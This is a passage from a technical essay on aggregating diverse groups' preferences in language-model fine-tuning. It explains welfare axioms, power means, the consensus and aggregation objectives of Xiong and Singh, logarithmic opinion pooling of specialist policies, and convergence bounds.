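
The axioms in the first two conditions allow an observer to read utilities off choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility lies halfway between those of A and C. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the value of a lottery is their average, weighted by probability. Harsanyi showed that, with a suitable choice of scale for each person's utility $u_i$, the overall value of a lottery $L$ is

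$$V(L) = \sum_{i} \sum_{x} L(x)\, u_i(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$.

The reason is mostly geometric. Under the first two conditions, the overall value of a lottery and its value for each person both vary linearly with the probabilities. Under the third, the overall value depends only on the individual values. A quantity that varies linearly and depends only on other linearly varying quantities must be a weighted sum of them.

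The sum is weighted because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. One person's utilities could run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and the theorem doesn't determine which range matches another person's scale. Harsanyi spoke of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, with everyone counting equally. Greaves accepts the objection that Harsanyi established at most a version in which people may count unequally. This leaves open how much weight a trainer should give each group, which is a large part of what the groups disagree about.

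Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a second objection. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank gambles, and they may not measure well-being. If a person's well-being were the square of their utility, both scales would still put outcomes in the same order, so the person's ranking of outcomes that involve no risk couldn't rule this out. The theorem would then recommend adding the square roots of well-being, which is a prioritarian rule. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory existed, words like "well-being" did not pick out one exact numerical scale. Harsanyi therefore could not have confused utility with a quantity utilitarians had already settled on, and using the scale that gambles reveal was a reasonable way to make their view precise. On her account, the dispute is about what "well-being" means. She may be right about the history, but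 a trainer still has to decide whether gains to a badly served group should count for more, and choosing a scale settles that question without an argument for the answer.

Harsanyi's setting fits language models unusually well because a policy is a lottery over responses. If each group values a policy by its expected reward, the first condition holds. A trainer who combines the groups' expected rewards in any way other than a weighted sum therefore violates one of the other two conditions.

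If one response gives two groups utilities of (1, 9) and another gives them (9, 1), max-min ranks the two equally, because each leaves one group with 1. A policy that produces each response half the time has expected utilities of (5, 5), so max-min ranks it above both. This violates expected utility theory, in which a coin toss between two equally good options can't be better than either. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this part of Harsanyi's argument in 1967, arguing that a coin toss can be better because it gives everyone a fair chance. The trainer could avoid the conflict by taking the lowest utility for each response and averaging across responses. The mixed policy would then score 1, less than a third response with utilities (4, 4). But both groups expect 5 from the mixed policy and 4 from the third response, so the trainer would be overruling a unanimous preference.

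Neither violation is clearly disqualifying. Letting the overall ranking depart from expected utility seems the smaller problem here, because users send a model many prompts and a group that does badly on one response may do well on the next. Xiong and Singh first write their non-linear formula for the rewards of a single response, but then define their target sets using a policy's expected rewards. Only the second version gives a policy credit for mixing responses.

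### How the axioms lead to power means

Harsanyi's conditions lead to weighted sums. A different set, which allows for a concern with inequality, leads to a larger family. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, which Xiong and Singh cite for their formulas, lists the axioms for a measure that combines non-negative utilities of groups with given weights. In plain words:

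- Monotonicity: if some group gains and none loses, welfare goes up.
- Symmetry: the groups' names don't matter, so if two groups swap both their utilities and their weights, welfare stays the same.
- Continuity: tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking of outcomes.
- Independence of unaffected people: if a group has the same utility in both of two outcomes, the level of that utility has no effect on which outcome is better.
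- Scaling: multiplying every utility by the same number multiplies welfare by that number.
- Unit scale: if every group has a utility of 1, welfare is 1.
- Equalising transfers: moving utilities closer to their average, without changing the average, never lowers welfare. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.

Independence makes it possible to score each group separately and add up the scores, so the ranking of outcomes depends on a sum $\sum_i w_i f(u_i)$ with weights $w_i$ and some increasing function $f$. Scaling then narrows down $f$. If multiplying every utility by the same positive number $c$ leaves the ranking unchanged, $f(cu)$ has to be a stretched or shifted copy of $f(u)$ for every $c$. The only functions that behave this way are the logarithm and powers of $u$, with a minus sign on negative powers so that they increase with $u$. This step is known as the Debreu–Gorman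 theorem.

Scaling and unit scale together fix the units of the result. If every group has a utility of 7, welfare must also be 7, which is only possible if the last step of the formula reverses $f$. With weights that sum to one, the result is the weighted power mean:

$$M_p(u; w) = \begin{cases} \left(\sum_i w_i\, u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} & \text{if } p \neq 0, \\[4pt] \prod_i u_i^{\,w_i} & \text{if } p = 0. \end{cases}$$

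As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum, which is max-min's measure of welfare. As $p$ rises towards infinity, it approaches the maximum. The axiom on equalising transfers excludes every $p$ above 1, because those values give a higher score to a more unequal split of the same total utility. It permits $p = 1$, the ordinary average, which is the same however that total is split.

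The outcomes (1, 9) and (4, 4) show what the parameter does when the two groups have equal weights.

| Value of $p$ | Name | Welfare of (1, 9) | Welfare of (4, 4) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 5 | 4 | (1, 9) |
| 0.5 | | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 1 | 4 | (4, 4) |

At $p = 0.5$, the square roots of 1 and 9 are 1 and 3, their average is 2, and squaring that gives 4. If both groups had the utility in the third column, the result would be as good as (1, 9). At $p = 0$ this utility is 3, so a trainer who uses the geometric mean would accept a drop in the average from 5 to 3, or 40%, in return for perfect equality. Cousins shows that this percentage is the Atkinson index, which economists have used since 1970 to measure income inequality. Choosing $p$ therefore means deciding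 how much total satisfaction to give up for a more even distribution, which the axioms do not determine.

The weights can matter as much as $p$. If the first group has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, (4, 4) wins even at $p = 1$, by 4 to 2.6. With the weights reversed, (1, 9) wins at $p = 0$ by about 5.8 to 4. Only the minimum ignores the weights. Cousins suggests weighting groups by size. Splitting a group into two halves with the same utility then doesn't change welfare, because the weights of the halves add up to the original weight.

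Cousins goes too far in concluding that power means are effectively the only reasonable family of welfare functions, because some respectable measures violate the independence axiom. One type, related to the Gini index of inequality, weights utilities by their rank. With three groups, it might multiply the lowest utility by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1. Consider a choice between (1, 9) and (4, 4) for two groups that leaves the third unaffected. If the third group has a utility of 10, the unequal outcome wins by 31 to 30. If it has a utility of 0, the equal outcome wins by 12 to 11. Someone who thinks that fairness depends on how people stand relative to others could welcome this reversal and reject the axiom that excludes it.

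The family also breaks down for negative utilities. The square root of −9 is not a real number, and for $p$ of zero or below, a single group at zero brings the whole measure to zero. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which used the family to choose consensus statements, states the required assumption openly: "for simplicity", it treats people's preferences as cardinal and comparable. (It writes $\alpha$ for $1 - p$ and calls it the degree of inequality aversion, so its average is at $\alpha = 0$ and its minimum at $\alpha = \infty$.)

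Unusually, Xiong and Singh use power means with $p \le 1$ to combine the objectives within a single group's view, such as harmlessness and humour. They say that the same axioms apply, and most of them transfer well enough. The equalising axiom is harder to justify because it is meant to protect people from being left behind, and nobody suffers an injustice when a response scores low on humour and high on harmlessness. A group may still prefer balanced responses, but that would be a matter of taste, which the trainer would have to learn from the group.

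### Malfare, or combining losses

Xiong and Singh combine the groups' views by combining their losses, where lower is better. Each group's loss is the squared distance between the policy's reward vector and the group's target set. Cousins introduced the term "malfare" for a combined measure of losses, to be minimised. Machine learning usually works with losses, such as error rates, so with malfare the trainer doesn't have to invent a utility scale.

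Most of the axioms carry over unchanged, but the one on equalising transfers has to be reversed so that moving losses closer to their average never raises malfare. This changes the permitted exponents from $p \le 1$ to $p \ge 1$. For example, losses of (1, 9) and (5, 5) have the same average. At $p = 2$ their malfare is about 6.4 and 5, so the even distribution is less bad. At $p = 0.5$ the figures are 4 and 5, so a trainer minimising malfare would put most of the harm on one group. This happens because low exponents give the most influence to the smallest numbers, which are the utilities of the worst-off groups but the losses of the best-off groups.

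Treating each loss as a negative utility and maximising welfare works only for some aggregates. It works for the average, and for minimising the largest loss, which is the same as maximising the smallest utility. It fails for the other power means, because they require non-negative numbers. Subtracting each loss from a large constant can make the utilities non-negative, but the choice of constant affects the answer. For example, take losses of (0, 8) and (5, 5). Subtracting from 10 gives utilities of (10, 2) and (5, 5), and the geometric mean favours the equal outcome, by 5 to about 4.5. Subtracting from 20 gives (20, 12) and (15, 15), and the geometric mean favours the unequal outcome, by about 15.5 to 15. Cousins proves that as the constant grows, every power mean with a finite exponent behaves more like the plain average, so the protection for badly served groups fades. Some losses also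 have no upper limit, so no constant is large enough for them.

Malfare also has a practical advantage, because trainers can only estimate a group's utility or loss from a sample. Suppose that one group always gets a utility of 1, while another gets 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. The geometric mean of their expected utilities is 0.1. But a sample of 100 cases from the second group has a 37% chance of containing no successes, which would make the estimated geometric mean zero. Such a sample would move the ordinary average only from 0.505 to 0.5. Malfare with $p \ge 1$ avoids such jumps, because if the estimate of every group's loss is within 0.1 of the truth, so is the estimate of malfare.

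Even so, small groups remain difficult to protect. Cousins trained a simple classifier to predict from census-type data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, minimising malfare across five racial groups with an exponent $p$ from 1 to 32. The population was about 85% white, and at $p = 1$ the classifier did poorly for small, marginalised groups. As $p$ rose, losses generally fell for the groups where they were high, first mainly for Black people (9.6% of the data) and later for Native Americans (under 1%). But the gap between performance on the training data and on new data also widened, because a high exponent gave great influence to groups with only a few hundred members.

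Xiong and Singh's aggregation goal is to minimise

$$\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \zeta_n \big(d_n^2\big)^q\right)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1,$$

where $d_n$ is the distance from the policy's reward vector to the target set of group $n$, and the positive weights $\zeta_n$ sum to one. Squaring the distances builds in some aversion to inequality before $q$ has any effect. In the example with harmlessness and humour, a policy with rewards of 0.75 and 0.75 leaves each group 0.25 short of its demand. A policy with rewards of 1 and 0.5 satisfies one group and leaves the other 0.5 short. With equal weights, the average distance is 0.25 for both policies, but the average squared distance is 0.0625 for the first and 0.125 for the second. Even the lowest permitted exponent, $q = 1$, therefore favours sharing the shortfall, and higher values favour it more strongly. The formula has no setting that is neutral about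 how distances are spread.

### A consensus score that is also a power mean

The Polis score from opinion polling multiplies the groups' estimated levels of support for a statement. With $G$ groups, the power mean at $p = 0$ with equal weights is the $G$-th root of the same product. Taking a root doesn't change the order of the statements, so the score and the mean give the same ranking. The Polis score, which its designers describe as group-informed consensus, is thus also a social welfare function in which each group's utility is its probability of agreeing.

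This view of the score helps explain why, in the earlier example, longer library hours beat a street closure with more support overall. The groups had 900, 900 and 200 members. The table gives the power means for both proposals, using Polis's estimates of support.

| Weights | Value of $p$ | Longer library hours | Closing the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group size | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| By group size | 0 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
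| Equal for each group | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Equal for each group | 0 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

In this example, the result reverses because groups are counted equally instead of people. With equal weights, the library hours win even under a plain average, and multiplying the levels of support only widens the margin. When the weights follow group size, the street closure wins even at $p = 0$, where the levels of support are multiplied. In Xiong and Singh's formula, the trainer has to make the same decision by setting the weights $\zeta_n$.

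## How are the two goals turned into training objectives?

Training a model towards either goal requires a quantity that a computer can minimise. Xiong and Singh build this quantity for both goals from rewards that all groups share and a target set for each group. They then break both problems into a series of ordinary RLHF problems, each with a single combined reward, because those take much less computation to solve.

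### From shared rewards to target sets

Suppose there are $m$ objectives, each with its own reward $r_i$, which every group shares.

Group $n$ then has a weight $\alpha_i^{(n)}$ for each objective (the weights sum to one), an exponent $p^{(n)} \le 1$ and a threshold $c^{(n)}$. Its target set contains every vector of non-negative rewards whose power mean reaches the threshold:

$$W^{(n)} = \Big\{ z \ge 0 : \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i^{(n)} z_i^{\,p^{(n)}}\Big)^{1/p^{(n)}} \ge c^{(n)} \Big\}.$$

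Suppose a group weights harmlessness and humour equally and has a threshold of 1, and a policy has rewards of 1.6 for harmlessness and 0.6 for humour. At $p = 1$ the group accepts the policy, because the average is 1.1. At $p = 0$ it narrowly refuses, because the geometric mean is 0.98. At $p = -\infty$ it also refuses, because it requires at least 1 on each objective and the humour reward is only 0.6.

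The limit on $p$ also keeps the target sets convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable vectors is acceptable too. At $p = 2$, the same group would accept (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), each with a power mean of about 1.06, but refuse their average, (0.75, 0.75). The training method relies on convexity because a convex set has exactly one nearest point to any vector outside it.

A policy's reward vector includes the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model:

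$$S(\pi) = \big(\mathbb{E}[r_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}[r_m]\big) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})\,(1, \dots, 1).$$

The same penalty is subtracted from the reward on every objective. A policy that earns 1.1 on both objectives with a penalty of 0.2 therefore scores (0.9, 0.9) and fails a group that wants 1 on each. The thresholds thus apply to reward minus the drift penalty, which is not quite what a group would have in mind if asked how funny the model should be.

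### The two formulas

These definitions fill in the terms of the two formulas from earlier, where $\zeta_n$ is the weight of group $n$ and $q \ge 1$:

$$\text{consensus:}\quad \min_\pi \; d\Big(S(\pi), \bigcap_{n=1}^{N} W^{(n)}\Big), \qquad\qquad \text{aggregation:}\quad \min_\pi \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \zeta_n\, d\big(S(\pi), W^{(n)}\big)^{2q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The formula for the second goal, which Xiong and Singh describe as maximising "the aggregated objective across all groups", is narrower than a general combination of utilities. A group anywhere inside its target set has a distance of zero, so raising its satisfaction further does not change the objective. One group's large surplus therefore cannot outweigh another's small shortfall, as it could in a utilitarian sum. Trainers could get round this by setting the thresholds far above what any policy can reach. For groups with $p = 1$, the formula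 then behaves more and more like a weighted sum of utilities, for the same reason that subtracting losses from a very large constant did in Cousins's analysis. But the thresholds would no longer represent what any group finds acceptable.

Straight-line distance also weights groups in a way that nobody chose. A group that cares only about humour and is 0.25 below its threshold is at a distance of 0.25. If a second group has $p = 1$, weights harmlessness and humour equally, and has an average 0.25 below its threshold, the nearest acceptable point is 0.25 higher on both objectives, at a distance of about 0.35. Squaring the distances makes the second group's shortfall count twice as much as the first's, although both groups are equally far below their thresholds.

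Near-duplicates in the list of objectives have a similar effect. Suppose trainers measure harmlessness with two reward models that always agree. Every shortfall in harmlessness then enters the consensus distance twice, so duplicating an objective changes the consensus goal, although duplicating a group does not. In the example below, the second reward model would move the best policy from 0.75 on each quality to about 0.83 on harmlessness and 0.67 on humour.

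### The two-group example

In these terms, one group in the earlier example puts all its weight on harmlessness and the other puts all its weight on humour. Both have a threshold of 1. Rewards are non-negative and sum to at most 1.5, and the example omits the KL penalty. Harmlessness comes first in each reward vector.

The consensus policy scores (0.75, 0.75), as before, and with equal group weights the aggregation goal has the same solution for every $q$.

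That answer is easy to find only because the example lists the achievable rewards. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so trainers can find out which rewards are achievable only by training policies.

### Projecting, training and averaging

Suppose trainers could cheaply solve any problem in which the objectives have fixed weights $\theta_i$ that sum to one:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{i} \theta_i\, S_i(\pi).$$

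This is a linear problem, since the combined reward is a weighted sum. Xiong and Singh's method solves a sequence of them and adjusts the weights as it goes. For the consensus goal the steps are:

1. Pick any starting weights and find the best policy for them.
2. Average the reward vectors of all the policies found so far.
3. Project this average onto the target, that is, find the nearest point in the overlap of the target sets.
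4. Subtract the average from that point. The difference, rescaled to sum to one, gives the next weights.
5. Solve the new linear problem and go back to step 2. After $T$ rounds, return a policy that picks one of the $T$ policies at random for each response.

The weights are never negative, because every target set allows unlimited reward on every objective, so the nearest point is never below the average on any of them. Step 3 also takes little compute, because it is a geometry problem with one dimension per objective, usually a handful, and involves no training.

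In the two-group example, let the method start with all the weight on harmlessness and break ties in favour of harmlessness.

| Round | Weights (harmlessness, humour) | New policy scores | Average so far | Distance to the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.354 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.354 |
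| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.412 |
| 6 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.354 |

After round 1 the nearest point in the overlap is (1.5, 1). The average falls short of it only on humour, so the next direction is (0, 1), and the resulting policy brings the average to (0.75, 0.75). In round 3 every policy whose rewards sum to 1.5 is equally good for the weights (0.5, 0.5), and the tie-break happens to pick an extreme one. This makes the two average rewards unequal, and the next round corrects it. The imbalance shrinks over time because each new policy is a smaller part of the average.

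The balance comes entirely from choosing at random between the policies in the table, none of which is a compromise. A user gets either a harmless response with no humour or a funny one that isn't harmless, so the groups are served equally on average, but each is served badly half the time. In a real model, the KL penalty makes the difference between policies less extreme because it rules out ties and pulls each policy back towards the starting model, but the returned policy is still a lottery over policies.

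If the developer knows which group each user belongs to, a shared lottery gives users less utility than they could get. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a case with two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite response and 0 from the other. Any lottery shared by all users has an average utility of one half, while a model that can distinguish the types can give each its favourite and average 1. Xiong and Singh assume a shared policy in both of their goals.

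For the aggregation goal, the method projects the average onto each group's target set separately and then combines the gaps. Following the slope of the formula at the current average $\bar V$, the new weights are proportional to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \zeta_n\, d_n^{\,2(q-1)} \big(\Pi_n(\bar V) - \bar V\big),$$

where $\Pi_n(\bar V)$ is the nearest point in the target set of group $n$ and $d_n$ is the distance to it. A satisfied group drops out, since its gap is zero. At $q = 1$ each remaining group pulls in proportion to its gap. After round 5 the gaps are 0.1 for the harmlessness group and 0.4 for the humour group, so with equal group weights the humour group pulls four times as hard. At $q = 2$ it pulls 64 times as hard.

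David Blackwell's 1956 approachability result covered repeated games. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, extended it to games in which each episode has many steps and the player must learn how the game works, and Xiong and Singh build on their version. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) applies the same rule outside games, to control problems that run indefinitely. The paper argues that fixing the weights in advance takes thorough knowledge of the domain, whereas a trainer using projection specifies the target and the procedure finds the weights.

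### Why linear problems are cheap

All this would be no help if every round meant training a language model from scratch. The saving comes from the ideal solution for a single reward, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy trained on objective $i$ alone, which can be called a specialist. For a weighted sum of rewards, the best policy is

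$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta \sum_i \theta_i r_i(x,y)} \;=\; \prod_i \Big(\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r_i(x,y)}\Big)^{\theta_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\theta_i}.$$

The middle step works because the weights sum to one, so the powers of $\pi_{\text{base}}$ multiply back to a single copy. The best policy for any mixture of objectives is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists. With three objectives, a trainer trains three specialists and changes only the exponents in later rounds. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out how much this matters when users differ, since even a few objectives can be weighted in an unlimited number of ways.

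If the reward for each response is a non-linear combination, such as a power mean of harmlessness and humour, $e^{\beta r}$ no longer splits into one factor for each objective, so a trainer who changes the exponent has to train again. Xiong and Singh's method keeps the non-linear part in the projection, where it takes almost no computation, and uses the language model only for linear problems.

The formula holds only if all the specialists share a starting model and a value of $\beta$. A specialist trained with twice the $\beta$ enters the product with its reward doubled, which has the same effect as doubling its weight before rescaling. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, finds the same effect among models that repeatedly adjust to one another's policies. When there is an outside standard of quality, each model's influence is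 its share of the network's attention divided by the strength of its KL penalty, so a model with a weak penalty has more influence even if no one chose to give it more.

The formula also applies to whole responses, but language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Computing it exactly would require adding up the products over every possible response. Shi and colleagues therefore approximate it by combining the specialists' probabilities for the next token and repeating this at each position. Suppose that two specialists each give "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of a reply. After "Yes", they agree completely on how to continue. After "No", there are two possible continuations, to which one specialist gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the exact formula begins with "Yes" 62.5% of the time, because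 the specialists' disagreement after "No" lowers the products for those replies. Combining token by token begins with "Yes" only 50% of the time, because it chooses the first token without taking later disagreement into account.

Running the combined model also takes more computation, because every specialist has to process each token. The method still has to estimate each combined policy's expected rewards by generating responses and scoring them, which is presumably why Xiong and Singh call their practical algorithm "nearly training-free" rather than training-free.

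### Logarithmic and linear pools

Statisticians knew this geometric mean long before anyone trained a language model on human preferences. They call it the logarithmic opinion pool and use it to merge several experts' probabilities. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares it with the linear pool, which is the ordinary weighted average. If one expert gives two outcomes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), another gives (0.5, 0.5) and both have equal weight, the linear pool is (0.7, 0.3). The logarithmic pool multiplies the two experts' probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root, which gives about 0.67 and 0.22, then rescales these to sum to one, giving (0.75, 0.25). The pooled odds of 3 to 1 are the geometric mean of the experts' odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1.

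With two options the gap between the pools is small. It can be much larger when there is a third option that everyone finds tolerable. Take the earlier prompt about physically disciplining a pet, and suppose that a specialist in informativeness and a specialist in harmlessness have these probabilities:

| Response | Informative specialist | Harmless specialist | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
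| List of methods | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.355 | 0.18 |
| Warning, then milder methods | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.355 | 0.18 |

The linear pool mostly picks one of the specialists' two favourite responses, with about equal probability. The logarithmic pool mostly gives the middle response, although it is neither specialist's first choice. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar contrast in merging forecasts, where linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while logarithmic pooling emphasises regions of consensus and is sensitive to probabilities near zero. If the harmless specialist's probability for the list fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, the logarithmic pool would produce the list about 2% of the time, while the linear pool would still produce it 35% of the time.

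Each pool is also the distribution nearest to the specialists under a particular measure of distance. According to *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the logarithmic pool $\pi$ minimises the weighted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$, and the linear pool minimises the weighted sum with the arguments reversed, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$. RLHF already uses the first direction for its drift penalty. This direction heavily penalises producing responses that a specialist would hardly ever give, but only lightly penalises leaving out responses that a specialist likes.

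Dietrich and List defend the logarithmic pool because experts get the same result whether they update their probabilities on new information before or after pooling, which isn't true of the linear pool. This carries over to training because multiplying probabilities by $e^{\beta r}$ has the same form as updating on evidence. A trainer who later adds a reward, such as one for protecting personal data, can apply it to every specialist before pooling or to the pooled policy afterwards, with the same result. The linear pool's appeal is that its probability for any event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. If two specialists make a joke in 10% and 50% of responses, a linear pool with equal weights makes one in 30%, but those two figures aren't enough to calculate the rate for a logarithmic pool.

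The philosophical defence of logarithmic pooling carries over less well. Dietrich and List regard it as suitable for people who share the same evidence and want a well-founded view of the facts, and linear pooling as better suited to representing everyone's opinion fairly. A specialist model's probabilities describe its tendency to produce certain responses, not its opinions about facts. The case for logarithmic pooling here is just that the result maximises the weighted reward.

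Xiong and Singh's method uses both pools. Within a round, the policy is a logarithmic pool of the specialists. Across rounds, the method returns a linear pool, because each response comes from one round's policy chosen at random. Their practical algorithm instead averages the weights from seven rounds and uses them to form a single logarithmic pool. For the pet prompt, if the rounds alternated between the two specialists, the original method would return the linear column of the table and the practical one would return the logarithmic column. I expect most users would prefer the practical version, because it produces compromises where the original alternates between extremes. But a guarantee for the random mixture doesn't automatically apply to the practical version, which is a different policy.

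### How quickly the average approaches the target

The simplest guarantee assumes that the trainer knows the rewards, solves each linear problem exactly and has convex target sets. Let $D_t$ be the distance from the average to the target after $t$ rounds, and let $B$ be the largest distance between any policy's reward vector and a point onto which the method projects. Suppose that some policy does reach the target. Each new policy is the best available in the direction of the nearest target point, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the point itself. Writing the new average in terms of the old one and applying Pythagoras gives

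$$(t+1)^2 D_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; t^2 D_t^2 + B^2, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad D_T \le \frac{B}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Halving the distance can thus take four times as many rounds. If no policy reaches the target and the smallest possible distance is $\delta$, a similar calculation gives $D_T \le \delta + B/\sqrt{T}$. This case matters more for groups in conflict. Yu and colleagues note that real target sets will often be out of reach because people choose them to suit an application. Their bound has the same form, $\delta$ plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, and their method doesn't require $\delta$ to be known in advance.

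The random mixture does at least as well as the averaged vector, because its expected rewards equal the average of the policies' rewards and its KL penalty is at most the average of their penalties.

The aggregation goal has a bound with the same dependence on $T$. At $q = 1$, each group can be given its own copy of the reward vector, scaled by $\sqrt{\zeta_n}$, and the copies joined into one long vector. The weighted sum of squared distances is then a single squared distance in a larger space, and the argument above applies to its square root. The argument still applies for larger $q$, but with $B$ multiplied by $\sqrt{2q-1}$. A trainer who wants strong protection for the worst-served group therefore needs more rounds. Under this bound, $q = 5$ requires nine times as many as $q = 1$.

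The two-group example converges faster than this. After an odd number of rounds $T$, its average differs from the balanced point by $0.75/T$ on each objective, so the excess distance shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$.

In practice, the trainer has to learn the rewards from comparisons. Xiong and Singh prove that their framework has sublinear regret, meaning that the total error over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than $T$, so the average error per round tends to zero. But extra rounds cannot make up for bad reward estimates. If the estimated reward vector of every policy may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ on each of $m$ objectives, even a perfect minimiser can end up $2\sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon$ further from the target than the best policy. With two objectives and errors of 0.1, that is 0.28, about 80% of the unavoidable distance of 0.354 in the example. For a real model, I suspect the quality of the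 comparisons matters far more than the number of rounds.

### The link to max-min

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the egalitarian rule from social choice theory by training one policy to maximise the lowest expected reward of any group, minus the KL penalty. Xiong and Singh prove a theorem that connects their method to this objective. For example, when $p = -\infty$, the target set contains the vectors whose lowest reward is at least $c$. If $c$ is the highest value that the lowest reward can take, the policies at distance zero from this set are exactly the max-min policies. In the two-group example, that value is 0.75.

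This works only if the threshold is right. Suppose humour required giving up more harmlessness, so that harmlessness plus three times humour could be at most 3. The max-min policy would still score (0.75, 0.75). But with a threshold of 1 on each objective, the closest policy scores (0.9, 0.7), and with a threshold of 2 it scores (1.5, 0.5). An ambitious target gives more weight to the total and less to the minimum, so groups that ask for more than they can get may end up with a less equal result. In aggregation, raising $q$ moves the formula towards the largest squared distance, which gives a max-min rule for shortfalls instead of rewards.

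Max-min policies turn out to be logarithmic pools as well. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, prove that the best max-min policy is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists, with weights that make

$$\mathbb{E}_x \log \sum_y \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\lambda_i}$$

as small as possible. The sum inside the logarithm measures how much the specialists overlap. It is 1 when they are identical, and about 0.46 for the two specialists in the pet example with equal weights. Wang and colleagues first rescale each reward so that its own specialist earns exactly zero after the KL penalty, which means that their max-min rule compares how much each objective loses relative to the best it could have had. Without some such step, a reward that happened to be lower than the others on every response would largely decide the policy by itself.

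This result weakens one of Xiong and Singh's arguments for their method, that linear aggregation "rules out" policies that favor the worst objective. Wang and colleagues show that a linear problem with the right weights produces such a policy. A trainer can't know those weights before training, because they depend on which rewards are achievable together, but projection is one way to find them.

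## When do the two goals recommend different models?

A policy that meets every group's demands has zero distance under both goals, so it satisfies both. The goals can recommend different policies only when the demands conflict, and even then they sometimes recommend the same one. In the two-group example, where each group demands at least 1 on its own objective and the two rewards can sum to at most 1.5, both goals lead to rewards of (0.75, 0.75) if the groups have equal weights. With equal weights and $q = 1$, the aggregation formula is half the squared distance to the region both groups accept. Changing the size or number of the groups makes the two goals recommend different policies.

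### Majorities, small groups and copies

The table compares the two goals with a plain weighted sum of utilities. Each group's utility is its reward on the objective it cares about. Harmlessness comes first in each pair.

| Groups | Consensus | Aggregation, $q = 1$ | Plain weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with equal weights | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | Any split of 1.5 |
| Harmlessness group has weight 0.9, humour group 0.1 | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.95, 0.55) | (1.5, 0) |
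| A third group repeats the harmlessness demand, equal weights | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.83, 0.67) | (1.5, 0) |
| A third group, with weight 0.01, demands 1.4 on harmlessness | (0.95, 0.55) | (0.76, 0.74) | (1.5, 0) |

In the second row, the two shortfalls must add up to 0.5. At $q = 1$, the aggregation goal divides them in inverse proportion to the weights, so the majority falls short by 0.05 and the minority by 0.45. The consensus formula has no weights, so both groups fall short by the same amount, even though the majority is nine users in ten. The plain sum gives the majority 0.5 more than it asked for and the minority nothing. Under the aggregation goal, harmlessness above 1 doesn't count, so the humour reward never falls below 0.5, however large the majority. The minority here gains more from replacing the plain sum with aggregation than from replacing aggregation with consensus.

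The third row matters to anyone who draws up the list of groups, because with equal weights, an organisation that got itself listed as nine groups would move the policy to (0.95, 0.55), just as a 90% majority does. Weighting groups by population removes the incentive to be listed more than once, and consensus doesn't create that incentive.

Consensus has a different weakness, shown in the fourth row. Adding a group with 1% of the weight barely changes the policy under aggregation, but under consensus the group's stricter demand moves the policy as far as a 90% majority does under aggregation. Trainers therefore have to be careful about which groups they admit when using consensus, and about how much weight they give each group when using aggregation.

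Neither goal's preferred model satisfies any group in these cases. Squared distance rises slowly near zero, so the aggregation goal always takes a little from a satisfied group to help an unsatisfied one. A trainer who thought a near miss was worthless would prefer (1, 0.5), which fully satisfies the majority.

### Minimising the largest shortfall

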